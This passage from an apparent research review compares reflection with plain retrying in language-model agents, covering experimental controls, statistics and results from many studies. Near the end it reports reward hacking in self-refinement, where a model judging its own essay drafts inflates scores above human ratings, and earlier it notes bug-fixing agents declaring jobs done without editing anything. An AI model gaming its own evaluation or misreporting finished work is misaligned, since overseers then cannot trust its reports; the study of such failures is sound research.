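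Suppose two thirds of the 0.2364 came from variation between runs. With five runs of each version, the researcher would need about 240 tasks instead of 515, but 2,400 total runs instead of 1,030. Repetition therefore makes sense mainly when new tasks are harder to get than computing time. Each repeat should also begin with a new shared first trial, so that the average doesn't depend on one lucky or unlucky start.

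Running 200 tasks five times each does not give 1,000 independent results, because a task that is easy or hard in one run is likely to be so in the others. A fair comparison therefore averages each task's runs first, which can leave few observations. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a single run on five tasks in which one set-up led another by 0.054. An advantage of 0.300 on one task added 0.060 to the five-task average, more than the whole lead. Repeating each task three times gave a steadier estimate, but still only five paired observations.

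Tasks can also be related to one another. If the 200 orders come from 20 templates, with ten orders for boots, ten for lamps and so on, a lesson that helps with one pair of boots will probably help with the others. The researcher then has fewer independent pieces of evidence than it seems. Suppose the differences within a template have a correlation of 0.2. The standard error grows by a factor of

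√(1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 1.67,

where 9 is the number of other orders in the same template. The interval widens to between −5.3 and +17.3 points. On real tests, Miller found that allowing for related questions could triple the standard error. Bai and colleagues dealt with this by treating their 640 web tasks as 64 families.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

An experiment with this many conditions has many chances to produce a false positive. If reflection had no effect, five independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, would produce at least one about 23% of the time. The researcher should therefore name the main comparison beforehand and correct the others for multiple comparisons. Holm's method, a common choice, compares the smallest of five p-values with 0.05/5, the next smallest with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *evalci* (2026),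 a software library for comparing models, applies such a correction across every pair of models, not just the pairs a user chooses to report.

The plan should also fix the number of trials, the wording of the prompts and how to handle unreadable answers. How researchers handle these answers can matter as much as the reflection. Chen and colleagues, for example, found that apparent gains were differences in formatting. A researcher who tries ten reflection prompts and reports the best one should choose it on a different set of tasks from the one used for the reported result.

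*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which is about detecting unwanted changes in a model's behaviour, includes a null test that compares a model with itself. A study of reflection can use the same check by comparing two identical copies of the plain retry. If the analysis often finds a significant difference between them, the analysis is flawed.

The other check is needed before concluding that reflection makes no difference. An interval that includes zero isn't enough. The researcher has to decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, say 3 points either way, and then show that the whole interval lies within those limits. The interval from −0.7 to +12.7 extends far beyond them, so the invented experiment doesn't show whether reflection helps or is no better than another try.

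### A compact protocol

| Control | Rival explanation or error it addresses |
|---|---|
| Same model, tools, reasoning settings and starting state | Differences that have nothing to do with the reflection step |
| Equal effort on both prompts, with all task requirements in the first | A weak first attempt |
| Shared first trial | A lucky or unlucky start |
| Plain retry with equal trials | The benefit of another try |
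| Plain retry with equal tokens or cost | Extra computation |
| Majority vote, or a check that picks among independent attempts | A better use of the same budget |
| Raw feedback without a written lesson | Useful feedback, not useful reflection |
| Sham lesson of equal length about the wrong evidence | Extra text or a general push to change course |
| No answer key in deciding when to reflect or stop | Oracle help and hidden damage |
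| Several runs, averaged within each task | Luck in a single run |
| Standard errors calculated by task family | False precision from related tasks |
| Sample size, main comparison and exclusions fixed in advance | Too few tasks, or a favourable choice among many results |

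## Does reflection beat retrying on the same budget?

Bai and colleagues made the most direct comparison so far. They gave agents up to six trials at each task and compared plain retries with Reflexion, in which the agent read all its earlier lessons before each new trial. Both versions continued from the same first trial and stopped at their first success.

The tasks came from two existing test sets, MiniWoB and WebShop. MiniWoB consists of small web pages with tasks such as logging in, booking a flight or playing tic-tac-toe. Each new trial used a fresh example of the same kind of page, so a lesson had to apply to that kind of task in general. In WebShop, the agent tried to fill the same order on each trial. The agents used three lightweight models with extended reasoning turned off. The table gives success rates in percent and the ratio of tokens used by Reflexion to tokens used by the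 plain retry.

| Model and tasks | First trial | Six trials, plain retry | Six trials, Reflexion | Difference (95% interval) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniWoB | 75.5 | 87.3 | 88.9 | +1.6 (−0.6 to +4.1) | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, MiniWoB | 61.7 | 82.5 | 85.9 | +3.4 (−0.3 to +8.1) | 1.7 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX, MiniWoB | 62.3 | 82.5 | 81.2 | −1.3 (−3.3 to +0.8) | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, WebShop | 39 | 45 | 51 | +6 (0 to +12) | 3.1 |
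| GPT-5.4 nano, WebShop | 28 | 39 | 55 | +16 (+8 to +25) | 3.6 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX, WebShop | 33 | 50 | 46 | −4 (−12 to +4) | 2.1 |

Reflexion did better than plain retrying in four settings and worse in two. Plain retrying added 6 to 21 points. GPT-5.4 nano's success rate in WebShop was 27 points higher after six trials with Reflexion than after the first trial, and plain retries account for 11 of those points.

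Bai and colleagues also adapted two newer methods to the same test. In Dynamic Cheatsheet, the model keeps rewriting a sheet of notes. In ACE, it only adds entries to a playbook. Dynamic Cheatsheet beat plain retries in two settings and ACE in five, so each of the three methods lost to plain retries in at least one setting. The losses are less certain than the gains. If we apply Holm's correction to all 18 comparisons, which the study did not do, only two differences remain significant, both of them gains in WebShop: 16 points for Reflexion and 14 for ACE. The intervals also account only for the choice of tasks, not for chance variation between runs.

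### What the extra tokens could have bought

The agents had equal trials but not equal tokens. In the setting with the largest gain, a plain trial cost about 5,200 tokens. The extra tokens that Reflexion used would have paid for roughly 18 more plain trials at each of the 61 orders that retrying had left unfilled. Retrying would have had to fill 16 of those orders to catch up. The five retries had filled 11 of the 72 orders that failed at first, and if later retries had succeeded at the same rate, they would have filled

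61 × [1 − (61/72)^(18/5)] ≈ 27

more. The true number would be lower, since the orders that remain after six trials are the hard ones, and it might well be below 16. Without those extra trials, we can't say which agent would have won on equal tokens. For GLM-4.7-FlashX there is less doubt: Reflexion used more tokens in both settings and filled no more orders for them.

Some of the tokens went into longer trials. With GPT-5.4 nano in WebShop, the reflective agent took about 6.2 steps per trial and the retrying agent 3.6, so the lessons seem to have made it look at more pages before buying. GLM-4.7-FlashX also took more steps with lessons (7.6 against 5.5) but filled fewer orders, so taking more steps was not enough to improve results.

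### Following one diagnosis or trying something else

Bai and colleagues tested whether an agent should read its lessons before every new trial. They ran GPT-4o mini on 134 household tasks from ALFWorld, with six trials per task, and on 100 HotPotQA questions, with five trials per question. Before each trial after the first, the harness withheld the agent's lessons with a fixed probability ε, so the agent always saw them at ε = 0 and retried without them at ε = 1. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by the last trial.

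| Chance of withholding the lessons | ALFWorld | HotPotQA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.1 | 49 |
| 25% | 81.3 | 45 |
| 50% | 77.6 | 49 |
| 75% | 76.1 | 46 |
| 100% | 74.6 | 50 |

On the household tasks, the agent did best when the harness withheld a quarter of its lessons, scoring 5.2 points higher than when the lessons were always shown. But the interval for that lead runs from −3.7 to +14.2, and the same setting gave the worst result on the questions, so these results aren't enough to recommend it.

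On ALFWorld, the size of reflection's advantage depended on the number of trials. After three trials, the agent that always saw its lessons had solved 76.1% of the tasks, against 67.2% for plain retries. It solved no more tasks in the next three trials, while the retrying agent kept improving and narrowed the gap from about 9 percentage points to 1.5.

The two agents also solved different tasks. The agent with all its lessons solved 15 that the retrying agent missed, and missed 13 that the retrying agent solved. Bai and colleagues see a trade-off between using the lesson from a failure and exploring alternatives. A lesson commits the remaining trials to one explanation of the failure. If that explanation is right, the agent succeeds quickly, but if it is wrong, a fresh start has a better chance of finding another approach. This suggests running some trials without the lesson.

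The 15 and 13 are weaker evidence for this than they look, because two separate runs of plain retries would also solve somewhat different tasks by luck, and the study has no second run to show how different. The agents' actions in each trial are better evidence. Without lessons, the ALFWorld agent exactly repeated an earlier failed sequence of actions in about 38% of its later trials, compared with 11% when it saw its lessons. None of the 304 exact repeats on ALFWorld succeeded, while 19.5% of the changed sequences did. Lessons therefore did make the agent less likely to repeat what had failed. But plain retries were a weak baseline, since a harness could probably prevent many exact repeats with less compute by making the model's choices more random.

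An agent can change its actions but still act on the same bad idea. In one WebShop task, the Reflexion agent bought a kosher sea salt that didn't match the order, then bought the same salt in all five remaining trials.

Bai and colleagues designed a method called VEX² to avoid this. After each failure, the model reads the record of all failed trials and the number of trials left, R. It then writes out several different strategies, picks one for the next trial, and divides the remaining trials among them so that

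a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ = R,

where aᵢ is the number of trials for strategy i. The acting agent reads the whole plan, but nothing forces it to comply, and the model makes a new plan after the next failure. For the salt, the plan gave three trials to a different product, one to rechecking the options on the original, one to a new search and none to repeating the purchase. The agent succeeded on its fourth trial. This is an illustration, as the researchers chose the case by a rule that looked for such contrasts.

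VEX² beat plain retries in all six settings, by 1.6 to 6.6 points on MiniWoB and 8 to 17 points in WebShop. Four of the six intervals exclude zero, and the two that don't are both for GLM-4.7-FlashX. VEX² is a form of reflection, so this is good evidence that agents can learn from failed trials if the lesson keeps alternatives open. But it used 1.6 to 4.1 times as many tokens as retrying, and with GPT-5.4 nano in WebShop it was only one point ahead of Reflexion. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of budgeting trials, so listing alternative strategies might work just as well.

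### Stronger models and a reviewer who names the defect

*DecompGym* tested 12 more capable models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5, on 81 programming tasks each. In one task, the agent had to write a program that cuts a set of ordered widths from as few rolls of material as possible. The program had to use a prescribed method, finish within 60 seconds and come within 1% of the best possible result. A separate GPT-6 Astra judge read the code to check the method. Agents had up to ten attempts at each task. They succeeded on the first attempt 87.8% of the time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always did, so the evidence about retrying comes from the other ten models' 119 first-attempt failures.

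Retries succeeded 66% of the time with reflection (117 of 176) and 39% without it (110 of 281). These rates aren't directly comparable, because an easy failure may need only one retry, while a hard one can add nine failed retries to the count. Retrying without reflection left more failures unsolved, so more of its retries went to hard ones. The first retry is a fairer comparison because both versions faced the same 119 failures. Reflection solved 94 of them (79%), and plain retrying solved 67 (56%). That 23-point gap is still large, though slightly smaller than the 27-point gap across all retries.

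Most of reflection's advantage over retrying comes from one model and one rule. The instructions told agents to label a solution "optimal" only if the program had proved that nothing better exists, and otherwise to label it "feasible". Claude Sonnet 5 kept breaking this rule. On one cutting task, the reflective agent's first program found the best possible answer, 87 rolls, but the judge rejected it because it called the answer optimal without a proof. The agent read the judge's reasons and added the missing check. Its second program returned the same 87 rolls and passed. Without reflection, the model made the same mistake in all ten attempts. Both versions had the rule in their instructions, so the reflective agent learned from the judge only that it had broken the rule.

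That is a real repair, and users may care whether a program's claims are justified, but it is a narrow kind of learning. On the first retry, reflection solved 27 extra tasks, 17 of them with Claude Sonnet 5. That lead would have been only 8 tasks if the judge had overlooked unproven labels on otherwise good solutions. Even under the strict rule, the lead had fallen to 7 by the tenth attempt.

After the judge had named a defect, reflection succeeded in 41 of 44 attempts, compared with 38 of 101 for plain retries. Reflection succeeded in only 25 of 64 attempts after a disappointing result, when the agent learned that it had missed the target but not by how much. Of the 59 reflective retries that failed, 43 were misses of this kind. The agents wrote a diagnosis in both situations, so writing one was evidently not enough when nobody had told them what was wrong.

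Reflection increased token use for nine of the eleven models with comparable counts. Claude Sonnet 5 used 27% more tokens with reflection but took 11% less time, because it needed fewer attempts. The extra tokens seem worthwhile for a model that keeps making the same mistake. Most of the other models rarely failed twice, so reflection had little room to improve their results.

### The lesson, the transcript or just better instructions?

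*DecompGym* can't show how much of the gain came from the agents' own advice, as opposed to the old code and the judge's reasons. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested similar kinds of information separately in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* They retried 181 failed attempts by GPT-5.4 mini to fix real bugs in Python projects, each under five conditions. The table gives the percentage of retries that passed the tests for the bug, and the percentage that did so without failing other tests in the project.

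| Added to the retry | Fixed the bug | Fixed it and failed no other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.8 | 28.2 |
| Transcript of the failed attempt | 39.2 | 33.1 |
| Lesson written by the model | 37.2 | 35.6 |
| Automatic digest of the test results | 35.4 | 30.4 |
| Lesson and digest | 39.8 | 30.9 |

Every addition did slightly better than a plain retry, but none of the differences was significant. The lesson did no better than the transcript it summarized (−1.7 points, interval −8.7 to +4.9). The lesson may be safer, since retries given the earlier test output failed other tests more often, but Ye and colleagues found this only in a later analysis, and the counts are small.

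Much of the benefit seems to have come from persistence. About 31% of plain retries ended without changing any source file, often because the agent declared the job done. That share fell to 14% when agents had the transcript and 18% when they had the lesson. In a separate test, telling agents only that the earlier attempt had failed had no significant effect, so they apparently needed some record of what had happened. When agents did edit a file, it was nearly always the right one, with or without a lesson.

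Prices allow a rough comparison on equal budgets. A plain retry cost about 2.1 cents and a retry with a lesson about 3.0 cents. The difference would pay for a second plain retry on some 60% of the bugs that survived the first. If p is the success rate of one retry and ρ the correlation between retries of the same failure, which Ye and colleagues put at 0.40, giving every surviving bug a second retry would fix a further

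(1 − ρ) p (1 − p) ≈ 0.6 × 0.298 × 0.702 ≈ 12.5%

of all the bugs. About 60% of that brings plain retries to roughly 37.5%, level with the lesson's 37.2%. The estimate ignores the uncertainty in both figures, but on this evidence the lesson bought about as much as spending the same money on more attempts.

In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) used a sham comparison, which can separate the benefit of a diagnosis from the benefit of the text itself. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, write programs for a simulated robot arm that lifted and stacked cubes. After a failure, the harness looked up a fixed instruction for that type of failure, such as a reminder to grasp the object before lifting it. Within five retries, the model recovered from 85.3% of 252 failures with these instructions and 68.3% without them. The difference was still about 15 points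 when both versions had the same number of tokens.

So feedback beat retrying on an equal budget. But the model did just as well (86.1%) with instructions meant for a different type of failure, and also with one fixed instruction per task, though the intervals allow a difference of about 6 points either way. Putting the fixed instruction in the first prompt, with some other changes in wording, raised first-attempt success on new scenes from 19.3% to 36.9%. Better instructions apparently helped the model more than information about what had gone wrong.

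Those instructions were ready-made. In an earlier round of tests, when the model wrote critiques of its own failures, it recovered from only 56.0% of them, which was worse than retrying. Ready-made instructions could also do harm, as on a task that required grasping a nut by its rim, where an instruction to grasp objects at the centre cut the recovery rate from 97.5% to 82.5%.

### Correcting old answers or drawing new ones

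The copying that Li and Li found with failed proofs also happens with failed programs. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave small programming models up to eight retries on 378 short Python problems. When the models were given their failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 74.9% of the problems by starting afresh each time and 68.8% when it was given its failed program and test results and diagnosed the failure before rewriting. With 7 billion parameters, the two methods did about equally well, at 82.0% and 82.8% respectively, but reflection used 2.5 times as many output tokens.

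In ALFWorld, by contrast, lessons made exact repeats rarer, perhaps because the agent read only its lessons, while Verma's models could see the failed program. Diagnosing the failure still reduced near-copies by about a third compared with seeing the test results alone. The damage was smallest for the models with the best first attempts, presumably because a nearly correct program is worth editing. That may be why the much stronger models in *DecompGym* could revise their old code successfully.

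Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, reach the opposite conclusion to Verma. Four small models each wrote eight independent solutions to every mathematics problem, then continued, criticized and corrected each solution over four rounds. The most common final answer was selected. Average accuracy on five problem sets was 4.5 to 12.5 points higher than with a vote among eight uncorrected solutions.

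The two methods started with the same number of solutions but used very different amounts of computation. Generating eight solutions takes eight model calls, and correcting them takes another 96 (8 × 4 × 3), so a fair comparison would let voting use many more solutions. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't make an equal-compute comparison. They argue that extra solutions would mostly repeat the same few lines of reasoning. On one set of competition problems, the number of distinct lines grew only from about 1.2 with two solutions to 2.5 with 32. Voting might therefore level off early, but the experiment didn't test this.

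When the researchers removed the written critique and had the two Qwen models they tested simply rewrite their solutions, about two thirds of the gain over voting remained. The remaining 2 to 4 points depended on the model stating what was wrong.

### What the three positions gain and lose

Reflection can beat retrying when both get the same number of attempts. With reflection, GPT-5.4 nano led by 16 points in WebShop, and the gains on the first retries in *DecompGym* were also too large to call a tie. The evidence for reflection is weaker when the budget is money or tokens. The bug-fixing result looks like a tie at equal cost, and Reflexion's best result depended on 3.6 times as many tokens.

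VEX² best supports the idea that agents learn from their mistakes, because it beat plain retries with every model. The robot experiment is the hardest result to reconcile with that idea. If the agent had learned from a particular failure, feedback about that failure should have helped it more than feedback about another, but the researchers found no sign that it did.

The *DecompGym* agents did better when the judge had named the defect, which fits the conditional position. The WebShop results are a problem for it. Every model got the same orders and the same kind of feedback, yet Reflexion gained 16 points with one model and lost 4 with another. If that difference is more than chance, it can't come from how easy the task is to check. It would have to come from how well each model interprets a failed trial, which makes the position harder to test because nobody can rate that in advance from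 the task alone.

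## How to measure errors avoided, noticed and repaired

Most comparisons of reflection with retrying count the tasks an agent completes. Suppose three agents are asked to buy waterproof boots, and all eventually buy the right pair. The first reads that the top-listed pair is only water-resistant and chooses another. The second puts that pair in its basket but notices the problem at checkout and swaps it. The third buys that pair and orders the right one only after the shopper complains. All three count as successes, although only the first avoided the error and the third left the shopper with a parcel to return.

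A success rate also doesn't show when an agent makes fewer errors but still fails the task. An agent that has to buy five items might get four wrong, reflect, and then get only one wrong, but its success rate would still be zero.

### Repairs and damage

A simple improvement is to record whether the agent got each task right before and after reflection. Each task then falls into one of four categories.

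| | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | Kept | Damaged |
| **Wrong before** | Repaired | Still wrong |

In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) counted these cells for two open-weight models on the same 500 arithmetic problems. Each model solved the problems again after reading the other model's worked solutions, which is not quite self-reflection, but the cells are counted the same way.

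| Model answering | Kept | Repaired | Damaged | Still wrong | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, after reading Mistral's solutions | 305 | 32 | 114 | 49 | 83.8 → 67.4 |
| Mistral, after reading Llama's solutions | 163 | 263 | 10 | 64 | 34.6 → 85.2 |

On the second pass, Llama repaired 40% of its wrong answers and made 27% of its right ones wrong. The net change in accuracy, a drop of 16.4 points, doesn't show those repairs. Accuracy fell because Llama started with five times as many right answers as wrong ones.

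Total scores alone don't show how many errors an agent repaired and how many right answers it made wrong. Huang, Chen and colleagues reported that one round of unaided revision took GPT-4 from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 on GSM8K. As Reitich points out, GPT-4 may have made 8 right answers wrong and repaired none, or made 17 wrong and repaired all 9 of its errors. With an oracle, the score rose to 195. GPT-4 must have repaired four errors and made no right answers wrong in that case, because the procedure never reopened a right answer.

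Readers also need to check which denominator each study uses. Bilal and colleagues report repair and damage as shares of all questions, while Reitich divides repairs by the number of initially wrong answers and damage by the number of initially right ones. Mistral's 10 damaged answers are 2% of all the problems but 6% of its initially right answers.

If there are several rounds, comparing only the first and last answers can miss repairs that the model later undoes. Bilal and colleagues give an example where one of eight solutions to a geometry problem was right after the second and third rounds of correction but wrong after the fourth. Another of the eight had the right answer, 28°, throughout. In the second round, the model criticized that solution's reasoning and proposed an equation that would have made the angle negative, then reached 28° by another route. The four cells correctly record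 this as a right answer kept, but they don't record the bad diagnosis, which happened to do no harm.

### When reflection breaks even

The four cells lead to a formula for the net gain. Let a be the share of tasks the agent gets right at first. It flags a share s of its wrong answers for revision and repairs a share r of those. It also flags a share f of its right answers by mistake and damages a share d of those. Repairs therefore add (1 − a)sr to its accuracy and damage subtracts afd, so

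net gain = (1 − a)sr − afd.

Suppose an agent flags 60% of its errors and repairs half of the ones it flags. It also flags 10% of its correct answers and changes 40% of those to wrong ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 tasks.

| | 70% right at first | 95% right at first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 300 | 50 |
| Flagged | 180 | 30 |
| Repaired | 90 | 15 |
| Right answers | 700 | 950 |
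| Flagged | 70 | 95 |
| Damaged | 28 | 38 |
| **Net change** | **+62** | **−23** |

The same reflection step adds 6.2 points for the weaker agent and costs the stronger one 2.3. Setting the gain to zero gives the break-even accuracy:

a = sr / (sr + fd) = 0.30 / 0.34 ≈ 88%.

To break even at 75% accuracy, the agent has to repair its errors at three times the rate at which it turns right answers into wrong ones. At 95% accuracy, the ratio is 19, so if reflection turns more than one in 19 right answers into wrong ones, accuracy falls even if the agent repairs every error.

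Chen and colleagues use the same formula for models that revise only when their confidence is low. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) derives an equivalent formula and gives a real example of the loss. The strongest models, which had almost no errors left to repair, got slightly worse on questions about physical constants, even though the procedure supplied the reference value whenever it flagged a claim.

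The 88% applies only to the invented rates, and real rates vary with the model and the prompt. In one of Reitich's experiments, a model revising 357 programs that already passed their tests broke 28 of them, but it broke 100 when its prompt also included material from another model. Stronger models may flag fewer right answers by mistake, but the errors they do make are probably harder to repair. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy repaired 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 repaired 26.8% and a Claude model 29.1%. The DeepSeek figure is uncertain because a model with 94% accuracy makes only six errors per hundred questions.

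The same Claude model detected only 10.1% of its errors when asked about them. It presumably repaired the others by solving the problems again rather than by finding the mistakes. If an agent revises every answer regardless of what it notices, s and f are both 1 and the formula becomes (1 − a)r − ad. The value of s should therefore be based on whatever triggers revision in practice, not on a separate test of error detection.

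### Noticing a mistake and avoiding it next time

Measuring how often an agent notices its mistakes requires marking them first. In *BenchTrace*, Huang and colleagues' collection of recorded failures, two language models marked the failures and a human expert settled their disagreements over the most important ones. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B nearly always noticed that a trial had gone wrong. But even when they were given the steps where a failure occurred, GPT-4.1 named the right type of mistake in only 56% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 45%. Every trial contained a failure, so the test can be used to estimate s but not f.

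*BenchTrace* also introduced the failure avoidance rate, the share of test cases in which an agent does not repeat a kind of mistake it has been shown before. The agent first receives the record of a trial containing a mistake, such as repeating an action that the game had refused. It may then receive records of other trials without that kind of mistake. Finally, it takes over a trial that Huang and colleagues cut off just before the same kind of mistake occurred. Otherwise, an agent might never reach a situation where it could make the mistake, and would still get credit for avoiding it.

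A program checks whether the agent avoided the mistake. For errors in a single action, the agent passes if nothing it observes after the cut matches what the original agent observed during the mistake. For strategic errors, such as walking in circles, it passes if no stretch of its trial repeats half or more of the original observations.

The table shows the failure avoidance rate in percent for Qwen3-32B. The baseline agent learns nothing from earlier trials. RAG retrieves records of similar trials without writing lessons, Reflexion writes a lesson after each trial, and EvoTest combines retrieval with rewriting the agent's instructions. ReMem and MemRL select which memories to use, and AutoSkill builds a library of skills.

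| Method | Jericho (text adventures) | ALFWorld | BabyAI (grid navigation) | ScienceWorld | Web shopping | Travel planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30.1 | 15.4 | 24.0 | 51.2 | 57.8 | 33.6 |
| RAG | 29.0 | 14.0 | 40.5 | 57.6 | 60.2 | 37.1 |
| Reflexion | 31.9 | 16.1 | 24.5 | 57.9 | 53.7 | 35.9 |
| EvoTest | 38.1 | 21.3 | 27.6 | 64.5 | 58.8 | 37.1 |
| ReMem | 43.1 | 27.4 | 14.6 | 56.2 | 58.2 | 39.5 |
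| MemRL | 31.8 | 28.5 | 31.5 | 60.2 | 61.2 | 32.3 |
| AutoSkill | 30.8 | 17.1 | 30.0 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 35.9 |

Across the six tasks, Reflexion raised the rate by an average of only 1.3 points. Retrieving old records without any written lesson raised it by 4.4, and EvoTest, the only method that beat the baseline on every task, raised it by 5.9. With GPT-4.1, tested on two of the tasks, Reflexion did slightly worse than the baseline on both. These results count against the idea that writing down a lesson is enough to stop an agent from repeating a mistake, though both models date from 2025.

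An agent with a high avoidance rate can still fail. In BabyAI, ReMem had the lowest avoidance rate but won 33.5% of its games, far more than any other method, while RAG had the highest avoidance rate and won 8.9%. An agent can repeat a mistake and recover, or avoid it without making any progress. Huang and colleagues argue that the avoidance rate shows learning that the score doesn't, as in Jericho, where all the methods scored within two points of one another. They may be right, but the BabyAI results suggest reporting both the avoidance rate and the score.

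The program's verdicts are also only moderately reliable. A human annotator and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged 180 cases and agreed on 132. The program matched their shared verdict in 81.8% of those, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.538, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It did better on errors in single actions (88.6%) than on errors of strategy (74.2%). Leaving out the 48 disputed cases probably overstates its accuracy, since those are likely to be the hardest. A difference of a few points between methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

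### Do agents forget their lessons?

In the text adventures, Huang and colleagues varied how many trials the agent received from the lesson onwards and how closely the lesson matched the test. Each cell below gives the baseline's avoidance rate, then the average for the six methods that learn.

| Source of the lesson | 1 trial | 5 trials | 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same trial as the test | 23.3 / 33.4 | 32.1 / 32.6 | 8.3 / 21.9 |
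| Another trial of the same game | 44.4 / 39.8 | 30.4 / 31.5 | 12.5 / 13.7 |
| A different game | 26.7 / 34.7 | 23.3 / 32.6 | 20.0 / 20.4 |

The learning agents avoided fewer mistakes after ten trials than after one, and the researchers conclude that agents forget early lessons. But the baseline's rate also fell, although it stores no lessons to forget. In the top row, the learning agents' lead over the baseline was about 10 percentage points after one trial and 14 after ten. The test cases at ten trials may have been harder. There also seem to have been very few of them, because the percentages in that cell fit counts of one to four out of eleven or twelve. The experiment is well designed for measuring forgetting, but its results don't establish that the agents forget.

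There is better evidence that lessons can be too specific. When a lesson came from a different game in the trial just before, all six methods earned a smaller share of the available points than the baseline, between 17.6% and 23.0% against 23.9%. On average, they still avoided the particular mistake more often than the baseline did. One lesson from a detective game was useless in any other game because it consisted of room names and directions, including a warning never to enter the restaurant before checking the mayor's home. Another lesson from the same game was to examine any object received and read any document found, which could help in other games.

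### Recovery, repeated errors and harm along the way

The recovery rate is the share of initially failed tasks that an agent completes within a fixed number of further trials. It leaves out tasks the agent completed on the first trial, so it shows the effect of a lesson more clearly than overall success does. In the WebShop experiment by Bai and colleagues, GPT-5.4 nano's recovery rate was 38% with Reflexion and 15% with plain retries.

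Whether an agent avoids a mistake is a yes-or-no measure, so it also helps to count how often the agent repeats it. In the text adventures, Qwen3-32B repeated the target mistake at least once in 68% of cases with Reflexion and 70% without it, but the average number of repeats was 1.89 with Reflexion and 3.31 without it. Reflexion apparently did little to prevent the mistake but helped the agent stop making it. With GPT-4.1, Reflexion barely changed the average in the text adventures (from 1.74 to 1.64) and raised it in ALFWorld (from 0.28 to 0.46). A related measure, the repeated-error rate, is the share of all an agent's errors that repeat a kind it has already made.

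Some errors can't be undone, such as sending an email to the wrong person or buying boots the shop won't take back. Suppose an agent fills 180 of 200 boot orders correctly, but in 14 of those it first buys a wrong pair that can't be returned. Its success rate is 90%, but its rate of success without an irreversible error is 83%. The count of irreversible errors has to include every trial, because an agent that learns from failure could buy five unwanted pairs before it succeeds on the sixth trial.

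The cost per repair is the total cost of the retries divided by the number of failures they fix. In the bug-fixing experiment by Ye and colleagues, it was about 8.1 cents with a written lesson and 7.0 cents with a plain retry. If the lesson's small advantage is real, each additional bug it fixed compared with a plain retry cost about 12 cents. Bilal and colleagues instead report the accuracy gained per unit of extra computation. Compared with a vote among eight uncorrected solutions, correcting the solutions gained 17.1 points of accuracy per quadrillion arithmetic operations with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, and 1.4 points with one of 8 billion. Part of that gap arises because each call to the smaller model uses less computation.

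### One success or success every time

An agent that succeeds once in several runs may be useful for finding a proof, but a shop needs one that fills the order every time. Researchers therefore distinguish success in at least one of k runs, usually written pass@k, from success in every one of k runs, written pass^k. If each run of a task succeeds independently with probability p, these are

1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k.

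For p = 0.8 and three runs, they come to 99.2% and 51.2%.

The share of tasks an agent completes at least once can be much higher than the share it completes every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents twenty times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi K3 completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once but only 17.6% every time. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success rate (58.3%) but second by the share of tasks completed in all twenty runs (46.9%), just behind Claude Opus 5 (47.5%). If GPT-6 Astra had had a 58.3% chance of success on every task, it would almost never have completed one in all twenty runs, so it must have completed some tasks nearly always and others rarely.

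For this reason, researchers have to calculate both measures task by task. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimates are

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) and C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With two successes in five runs and k = 2, they are 0.7 and 0.1. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that an agent with no successes gets an estimate of zero for every k, with an apparent error of zero, although its true chance of success may be higher.

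A small gap between the share of tasks an agent gets right at least once and the share it gets right every time is a good sign only if both scores are high. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash scored 54.2% and 31.2% on these measures over three runs of one group of 48 tasks. On another 18 tasks, it scored zero on both, so there was no gap.

The choice of measure can also hide the problems that reflection is supposed to help with. *Claw-Eval* (2026) made agents' tool calls fail at random, up to 60% of the time. The share of tasks agents completed in at least one of three runs hardly changed, but the share they completed in all three dropped sharply. Reporting only the first measure would make it seem that broken tools do little harm.

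If a reflective agent gets up to six trials and stops at its first success, its score is much like the share of tasks solved in at least one of six runs. To find out whether the agent is dependable, a researcher has to repeat the whole procedure from the beginning, including the lessons, and count the tasks the agent completes every time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures repair and damage over whole sets of runs by counting the tasks that become reliable, and those that stop being reliable, when one setting replaces another.

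### Scores that rise without repairs

All these measures depend on an accurate judge of success, and reflection can raise a flawed score without fixing anything. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of this. A language model edited 23 college application essays over five rounds. The same model scored each draft and suggested changes, and human annotators separately scored the drafts using the same criteria.

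With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. Over the rounds, the judge's scores rose well above the annotators', which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. The problem was milder with GPT-4. The judge was still too generous, but the annotators' scores also rose in the later rounds.

Seeing earlier drafts seems to have affected the judge's scores. A copy of GPT-3.5 that saw each essay alone gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was clear when writer and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and not significant when they saw different numbers. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads the writer and judge to misread the criteria in the same way. A simple precaution is to have a fresh copy of the model, or preferably a person, score the final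 result without seeing earlier drafts.

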